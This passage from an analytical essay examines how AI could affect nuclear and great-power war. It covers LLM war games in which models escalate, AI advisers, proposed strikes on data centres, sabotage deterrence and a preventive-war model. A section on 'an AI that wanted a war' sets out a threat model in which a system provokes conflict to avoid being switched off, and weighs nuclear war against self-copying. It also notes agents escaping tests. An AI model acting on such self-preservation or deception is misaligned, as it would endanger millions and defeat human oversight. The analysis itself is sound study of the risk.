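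The models may also have learned from their training text that crises escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than how they cool down, and novels and films surely have the same bias. Nobody has tested this directly. Touchent's Japanese results fit the idea that the training text matters, but don't prove it. Japanese has many everyday words for the victims and remains of the atomic bombings.

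People also escalate in games. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a nuclear exchange and shocked its players. The game helped turn Washington away from the idea that a nuclear war could be kept limited. So a high rate of nuclear use in a game doesn't by itself show that models are more dangerous than people. To show that, researchers would need experienced officials to play Payne's game under the same rules, and no such comparison exists. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave people and six models the same four simulations, but the people were business students. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models in a dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This comparison is closer to real decisions, but the historical disputes match the game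 less closely.

### A model as a leader's adviser

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will keep control of those decisions. They count more loosely than Lin, who compared the published commitments of four states. A model is much more likely to affect a decision earlier, by summarising intelligence, predicting what the enemy will do or drafting the options a leader chooses from.

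Whoever drafts the options strongly influences the result. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers, the models rejected them in 19 percent of crisis questions and 39 percent of the others, often to propose a mixture or a conditional offer. A president who receives three options from a model will not see any it left out, and has little time to ask with only seven minutes to decide. Automation bias also makes it harder to question the list.

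When a model's advice varies from one run to the next, an official could also keep asking until it gives the answer they want. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An official who asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and can then show the president only that answer. The president would see what looked like an independent analysis and would not know about the other answers.

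A model's predictions of an enemy's behaviour could do as much harm as its recommendations. In two of Payne's games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched an attack that ended the game. In one of those games, Gemini had noted that the empty threats might be hiding a real strike. Human analysts make this mistake too, but if many offices use the same model, the offices may all make it at once.

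Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, write that AI could strengthen leaders' existing blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. AI could have these effects without intending to start a war or even consistently giving aggressive advice.

Governments and universities are also trying out models as stand-ins for an enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a war game held in November 2025 with NATO defence attachés to test whether AI could play a believable opponent. AI opponents could give officials far more practice than human games allow. But if the simulated enemy never makes concessions, as in Payne's games, officials may come to believe that offering a real enemy a way out is pointless.

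A well-tested AI adviser could also make a crisis safer. It could list diplomatic options that tired officials had forgotten, argue against the favoured plan or point out weak intelligence. Claude did something like this in Payne's scenario about an enemy first strike. It noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and warned that acting on flawed information could start the war the action was meant to prevent. Its first move was the mildest available short of a concession. Gemini, given the same story in another game, launched everything by turn four.

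Trained users may also be harder to mislead than most experiments suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less prone to automation bias than the general public and better at judging how far to trust AI. This is the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, and it suggests that training is worthwhile. The study does not cover heads of government, who may have had no such training.

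The case for an AI adviser is strongest in planning before a crisis and in crises that last days, when officials have time to check its advice. It is weakest in the minutes after a missile warning, because more reading material wouldn't give the president more time to decide, and GPT-5.2 stopped being cautious when it faced a deadline.

### What would show that a model's advice is safe to use

In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that war games run with language models should not inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, backed by evidence that others can check. Matlin thinks such games are useful for finding a model's failures but can't prove that it has none. One reason is that models may determine both what the players attempt and what happens as a result. In the 2024 experiment by Rivera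 and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote the account of each day's consequences for every model tested.

Good evidence would start with tests of the actual system a government planned to use. Jensen and colleagues warn that the same model may behave differently with other instructions, documents or tools, so results for a public chatbot may not apply to that system. Testers should then change things that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options, the language or the wording, and check that the advice stays the same. They should also add a deadline, swap the countries and have experts judge whether any change in the advice is justified.

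A model's worst advice may be rare, so testers need many cases to find it. To be 95 percent confident that a model recommends an unjustified nuclear attack in fewer than one case in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent cases with no failures, and the result would apply only to crises like the ones tested. Payne ran 21 games, which is far too few to rule out a problem, although it is enough to reveal one.

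Testers also need cases with a known answer. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are good candidates, but models have been trained on accounts of them and might recognise them. Testers would have to disguise the details and include scenarios in which the attack is real, so that a model couldn't do well by dismissing every warning.

The most important test would have experienced officials work through the same crises with the model, without it, and with a version that was deliberately wrong, as in the study of radiologists. If officials decided better with the model and still caught most of its mistakes, that would be much stronger evidence than any score from testing the model alone. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents the multiple-choice test to the public, argues that AI should support human judgement and not replace it. Scale AI also works on military decision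 systems, according to Rivera and colleagues, so someone without a product to sell should run the test with officials.

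## The proposal to strike Chinese data centres, and whether AI could start a great-power war

A government could also start a war over AI itself, without any machine misleading or advising it. If it feared that a rival was about to build a system that would make the rival unbeatable, it might attack the rival's data centres first. In September 2026 news sites reported that an American think tank wanted the United States to consider doing this to China.

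### What the think tank recommended

The headlines are based on CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) generally means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Stokes as suggesting such strikes and then calls the suggestion a recommendation.

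None of the report's nine recommendations is for a strike. The relevant one is that the government run an exercise exploring when and how it might try to prevent a Chinese AGI. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The body of the report includes strikes as one of several ways to intervene. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. At an online event a week after publication, he said the Pentagon and the NSA should start working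 out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

Stokes proposed studying an attack, but the OECD's entry described this as a proposal to carry one out. The difference may not reassure Chinese officials much, because a serious exercise would have to consider which buildings to hit and with which weapons, and officers could later use the answers in a real plan.

The report also contains a good argument against attacking. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He adds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is not the overriding goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley. If a Chinese AGI might change little, preventing it can't be worth a war with a country that has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. William Hartung,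 an American arms analyst, said it would be reckless to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, had already argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted to enforce a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI, whereas Stokes proposes an exercise in stopping one rival.

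### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, proposed a more general theory in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human abilities in every area that matters strategically. They argued that if one great power tried to build it alone, the others would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

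The threatened sabotage would start with hidden cyberattacks, for instance to spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If those failed, a state could attack more openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres or their power supply. A government that expected this would have little reason to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that the great powers were already in this situation and that making it more stable was the safest way forward.

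Data centres are large and fragile enough to make the threat plausible. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says a single training run could soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a security report which claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The details are secret, so outsiders can't check the figure. Governments have already started to treat data centres as targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

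Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that adversaries will take more interest in data centres as AI companies build more of them. American companies' centres abroad could be especially tempting targets, because an attack on one would hurt the United States without striking US territory.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and gives odds for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 percent). The second is that China would then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three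 gives about 25 percent. Delaney calculates no other combined figure, but the chances of the other outcomes can be worked out from the same odds.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause the delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
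| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The last outcome need not mean war, since the United States might continue its work in better-protected buildings. But if these guesses are roughly right, after an attack the theory would fail about two times for every three times it succeeded. That is a high failure rate for a form of deterrence when a failure could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

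### Where critics think the theory fails

AI development has no single obvious event, like a nuclear attack, that a government can threaten to answer. A company can add computers and train slightly larger models every few months, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*'s supporters can reply that a vague threat also deters. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Nobody has published exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. Small acts of sabotage could also show the leader in AI where the limits are, and give both sides time to negotiate before anybody used missiles.

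*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the theory also needs data centres to be secure enough to keep a model away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to follow the work and interfere with it. No company would choose this level of security for commercial reasons. A government would have to deliberately leave its most valuable technology open to spies from rival states, and hope that nobody else got in.

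The danger would increase if AI projects became too secure against covert attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-driven surveillance may make secret sabotage impossible, and that leading projects may learn to resist cyberattacks. A rival could then threaten only missile attacks, which would make deterrence very unstable.

Missiles are a particular problem because the warning systems described earlier can't detect what a missile carries. China's DF-41 and DF-5B missiles, which can reach the continental United States, are nuclear weapons. If China fired one at a data centre in Texas, even with a conventional warhead, American satellites would detect what looked like the start of a nuclear attack. An American strike would be ambiguous too. The B-2 bomber can carry conventional or nuclear bombs, so a Chinese officer who detected several would not know whether they were there to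 attack a data centre or missile silos.

A strike of this kind has already caused alarm in China. In June 2025, B-2 bombers flew undetected from the United States and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Chinese state media afterwards voiced fears that China's underground nuclear sites were vulnerable to similar attacks, according to a US Air Force think tank report described by The Washington Times (2026). The raid did significant damage, which supporters of preventive strikes could cite, but the United States was at war with Iran eight months later. Unlike China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

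China might also decide that it doesn't need to attack if it can steal or copy American models quickly enough to keep the American lead from growing large. Delaney thinks this is a reason to doubt that sabotage would happen, though he notes that China has fewer computers and might fall behind even with the same models.

### A model of preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. War destroys things both sides value, and they could avoid that destruction by agreeing on what the war would decide. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may fail to agree because the rising state can offer generous terms today but can't bind itself to keep offering them once it is stronger. German leaders feared such a shift in power in 1914, when they expected Russia's army to outgrow theirs within a few years.

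In a simple model of this reasoning, two states dispute something worth 1 in every period, such as control of a region. The winner of a war gets all of it permanently. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 now, but only 0.3 from the next period on. War reduces its income by 0.1 in every period afterwards, whoever wins. It values income in each period at 0.9 times the same income one period earlier, so a permanent income of 1 is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today.

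If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period, which is worth

(0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 5.

In the best possible peace, the rising state gives up everything this period, worth 1. From the next period it is stronger, and will offer only enough to stop the other side from fighting. A war would then be worth (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 2 to the declining state, so that is all it can count on. Counting the delay, peace is worth

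1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

The declining state attacks, even though a fair deal would have left both states better off. A promise of 0.55 per period for ever would be worth 5.5 to the declining state, more than the war is worth, but it has no reason to believe the promise.

The result depends heavily on the numbers.

| Change to the model | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
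| None | 5 | 2.8 | Attack |
| Its later chance of winning is 0.55, not 0.3 | 5 | 5.05 | Wait |
| Its chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in ten equal steps | 5 | 5.23 | Wait |
| War costs it 0.55 per period, not 0.1 | 0.5 | At least 1 | Wait |

In the third case, the declining state loses just as much power in the end, but only three percentage points at a time. The rising state's concessions in each period are enough to make up for the next small loss. In the last case, war is so destructive that the declining state gains more from a single period of full concessions than from fighting. With the original chances of winning, it stops attacking once the cost of war reaches 0.5, half the value of everything in dispute.

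A nuclear war would cause a far greater loss than that, which is the best reason to expect restraint. A leader might hope to avoid nuclear war by hitting only a few data centres. Suppose the strike causes a loss of 0.1 per period if it stays limited, but has a one in ten chance of leading to a nuclear war that causes a loss of 5. The average loss is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59, which is still too high. The strike looks worthwhile only to a leader who thinks escalation is very unlikely, and leaders probably think this most readily about cyberattacks.

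Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race in a series of more detailed games. When Root adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or a system that doesn't do what its makers intended, the two sides can have reason to cooperate on stopping the technology from spreading. In the simple model, the rising state's gain is purely the other's loss. But if the new AI might also harm the rising state, that state has a selfish reason to slow down, and its promise to do so is easier to believe.

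### Visibility, speed and belief in a decisive lead

In the model, the declining state knows how its chances will change. With nuclear weapons, it could often find this out. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a nuclear programme needs enrichment plants and leaves radioactive traces, but that AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have. Satellite images can show a gigawatt data centre and its power lines, but not whether the computers inside are training a superhuman strategist or generating videos.

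Spies can see more, and Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely because the projects' security is probably too weak to prevent it. But even a perfect copy of a rival's research files wouldn't show what the next model could do or how its owner would use it. Stokes warns that AGI may not arrive at a single moment or in a way that others can observe.

Uncertainty can make an attack more tempting. In the original model, the declining state might be 80 percent sure that its chance of winning will stay at 0.6, in which case the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. It sees a 20 percent risk that a secret breakthrough will cut that chance to 0.3, which would make peace worth only 2.8. On average, peace is worth 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 4.96, slightly less than the 5 it expects from war. The state could therefore attack even if it thinks a breakthrough is unlikely, and four times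 out of five there would have been no breakthrough to prevent.

AI could also make the shift in power unusually fast. The fear is that a company will automate its own research, so that each model helps to build a better one and a lead of a few months becomes impossible to close. Delaney expects this to take months or years, which is slow enough for China to notice. That pace is more dangerous than a sudden leap, which would leave a rival no time to attack, or a gradual change, which would let both sides adjust, as in the ten-step case.

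The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive can influence governments even if it is false. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas spread among American officials after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would be permanently dominant. A government that holds all three is in the model's worst case. *Superintelligence Strategy* was written to discourage a race, but it may reinforce these ideas by treating a rival's success as a threat that justifies sabotage.

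Credible promises could help. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its models' basic instructions that they must not help overthrow a foreign government, and must block attempts to build a model without this rule. But China would have to trust that nobody would secretly change the instructions, and the US government might not want to limit itself this way.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making it less disastrous to come second in the AI race. The idea comes from the Cold War, when rivalry became more stable after both superpowers had built forces that could survive an attack. A country would make its AI industry resilient, so that rivals would have less reason to attack it. In the model, anything that raises the declining state's later chance from 0.3 to 0.55 removes the reason for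 war.

This advice conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. According to Delaney, people who want the threat of sabotage to work should prefer remote data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not give them the highest level of cybersecurity. Frelinger and Mueller want an industry that can survive attacks. Their approach seems safer because it doesn't require governments to attack one another correctly under pressure. However, protecting data centres doesn't reassure a rival that fears what the AI inside them will do to it. For the situation to be stable, both countries would have to be hard to sabotage and confident that they could survive the other's success with AI, and nuclear weapons are the main reason for such confidence.

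### Whether AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles

A decisive lead in AI would mean little if a rival could still destroy the leading country's cities. The strongest version of the fear is therefore that AI will take away the rival's second-strike capability, which depends largely on weapons an enemy can't find, above all submarines at sea and missiles on trucks.

Shanahan thinks it would be especially destabilising if AI could detect and continuously track such weapons. A state that expected to lose them in a surprise attack might use them early in a crisis, and its opponent might be tempted to strike first while it knew where they were. He thinks the danger would be greater if either side had automated part of its launch process. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can keep track of a rival's submarines.

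AI might help find submarines by combining weak signals. A submarine makes a little noise and may slightly disturb the water above it. Neither sign is enough on its own, but a program that compares data from thousands of underwater microphones, drones and satellites could find a pattern that human analysts would miss. But the oceans are enormous, and the program can't recover a signal that no sensor recorded.

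The attacker would also need to find nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has a 35 percent chance of sinking all ten. Even with a 99 percent chance for each, at least one submarine would survive about 10 percent of the time. A single American missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads. The chances might not be independent, though, because a breakthrough that exposed one submarine could expose all of them.

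Mobile missiles are easier to see than submarines but can move after a satellite has seen them. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to track every launcher continuously and correct each missile's aim in flight. Bad weather, tunnels and decoys would make this harder, and Geist's work on deception suggests that AI would help the side that is hiding.

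Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could get round all this. An attack on the command system would have to cross air gaps, and an attack on the weapons would probably leave dozens of warheads intact. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also states that AGI has no reliable way to cross an air gap. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need all the air gaps to fail at about the same time, though individual ones do sometimes fail, as the Pentagon found in 2008.

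So a successful disarming attack on Russia or the United States remains very unlikely. Countries with smaller forces, such as North Korea or Pakistan, have less room for error, and China is somewhere in between. All of them may act on the fear of such an attack well before the technology for it exists. They could send more submarines to sea, which would make a surprise attack less attractive without making an accident much more likely. Or they could put missiles on higher alert and delegate the authority to launch, which would add to the risk of accidents described earlier.

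### An AI that wanted a war

In these arguments, AI changes people's reasons for going to war, but people still make the decision. An AI system with aims of its own could also provoke a war to achieve them. It might do so to make its human opponents destroy each other, or to keep governments too busy to switch it off. It would not need launch codes, because it could use the faked messages and false data described earlier.

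In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, with nuclear war as one of three scenarios. They concluded that extinction was unlikely even if all the world's nuclear weapons were used, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. They wrote that to threaten extinction by any route, an AI system would need to have that objective, control important physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people without being caught, and be able to keep running without human maintenance.

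That finding is only partly reassuring, because an AI system could provoke a war that killed a billion people, though not everyone, without meeting all four conditions. However, the requirement to survive without people points to a serious objection, which is that nuclear war would threaten an AI system trying to survive more than almost anything else would. AI runs on chips that come from a few extremely complex factories, in buildings that need constant power, cooling and repairs. A nuclear war would destroy much of this and kill many of the people who keep it working. According to Delaney, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage enough electronics to set AI development back by years.

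The objection doesn't cover every case. Robots might one day run the factories and power stations. A system might not value its own survival, or might misjudge how far a small conflict would spread, as people have often done. Like the declining state in the model, a system that expected its developers to replace it next month would gain nothing by waiting, so even a gamble with poor odds might look better. But nuclear war would be an odd gamble for a system that could try to copy itself to another computer, which would be easier and wouldn't threaten its power supply.

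An AI system could more plausibly cause a war while pursuing some other aim. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants had to advise the president on a response. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A mistake could mean retaliating against China when it was a victim of the same attack, or leaving a real Chinese attack unanswered.

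The exercise doesn't include an estimate of how likely such an attack is, but its starting point is no longer far-fetched, since several companies' agents have already escaped from tests. In those cases, the owners could at least help identify the agents. A government would find it much harder to prove that an agent loose in another country's networks wasn't acting on anyone's behalf.

### The case against expecting an AI war

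Wars between great powers have had political causes, such as disputed territory, threatened allies and leaders afraid of losing power at home. Sceptics argue that AI doesn't create these disputes and that blaming it distracts from them. The United States and China could fight over Taiwan, for instance, whether or not either had advanced AI. Delaney partly supports this view, because he thinks attacks on American data centres would be less hard to imagine if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, AI would be a reason to widen a war that had begun for other reasons.

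History also gives some reason to doubt that declining powers usually attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own, but it did not start a preventive war. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking the nuclear programme of China, which could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Since fear of a rival's nuclear bomb did not lead the United States to attack in either case, fear of a rival's AI may not lead a country to attack either.

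Nuclear deterrence makes restraint still more likely today. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other in border clashes and in several days of air and missile attacks, as India and Pakistan did in 2025, but never in an all-out war. A leader tempted by preventive war must weigh an uncertain future loss of power against the possible loss of the capital next week. This is a strong reason not to start a nuclear war deliberately, but a weaker reason not to launch a cyberattack that planners expect to stay secret, or a strike on a foreign data centre that they expect to stay small.

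Sceptics also question how much power advanced AI would bring. Perry World House notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its hacking tools. An AI that hacked better than people would still be far from leaving an enemy defenceless. However, this record comes mostly from human hackers, and recent progress in finding software flaws has made it a less reliable guide. The sceptics have a stronger argument about nuclear forces, since a country whose banks and power grid had failed could still launch missiles from a submarine.

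Armed forces also take a long time to use new technology well. Britain first sent tanks into battle in 1916, but no army showed what they could do with radios, aircraft and new tactics until 1940. The American nuclear force's floppy disks are a more recent example. If a country needed ten years to turn AGI into better weapons and train people to use them, the balance of power would shift slowly, as in the ten-step version of the model, and its rivals would have time to adapt. The Pentagon is trying to adopt AI much faster. Software is also quicker to distribute than tanks, but a country would still have to build the submarines and missiles that the software would control.

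Slow adoption is reassuring only if rivals know about it. Chinese planners may see American promises of rapid change but not the delays, just as American planners may take China's announcements at face value.

In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), specialists who accept that AI is dangerous disagree about whether the risk of war is greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI exists or in the race to build it. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. If uncertainty is the main problem, shortening it would leave fewer chances for a mistake. In the preventive-war model, though, faster development also makes the shift in power more abrupt, which gives the declining state a reason to attack rather than accept its decline peacefully. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if AGI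 matters less for military power than governments fear, and they learn this soon after it arrives.
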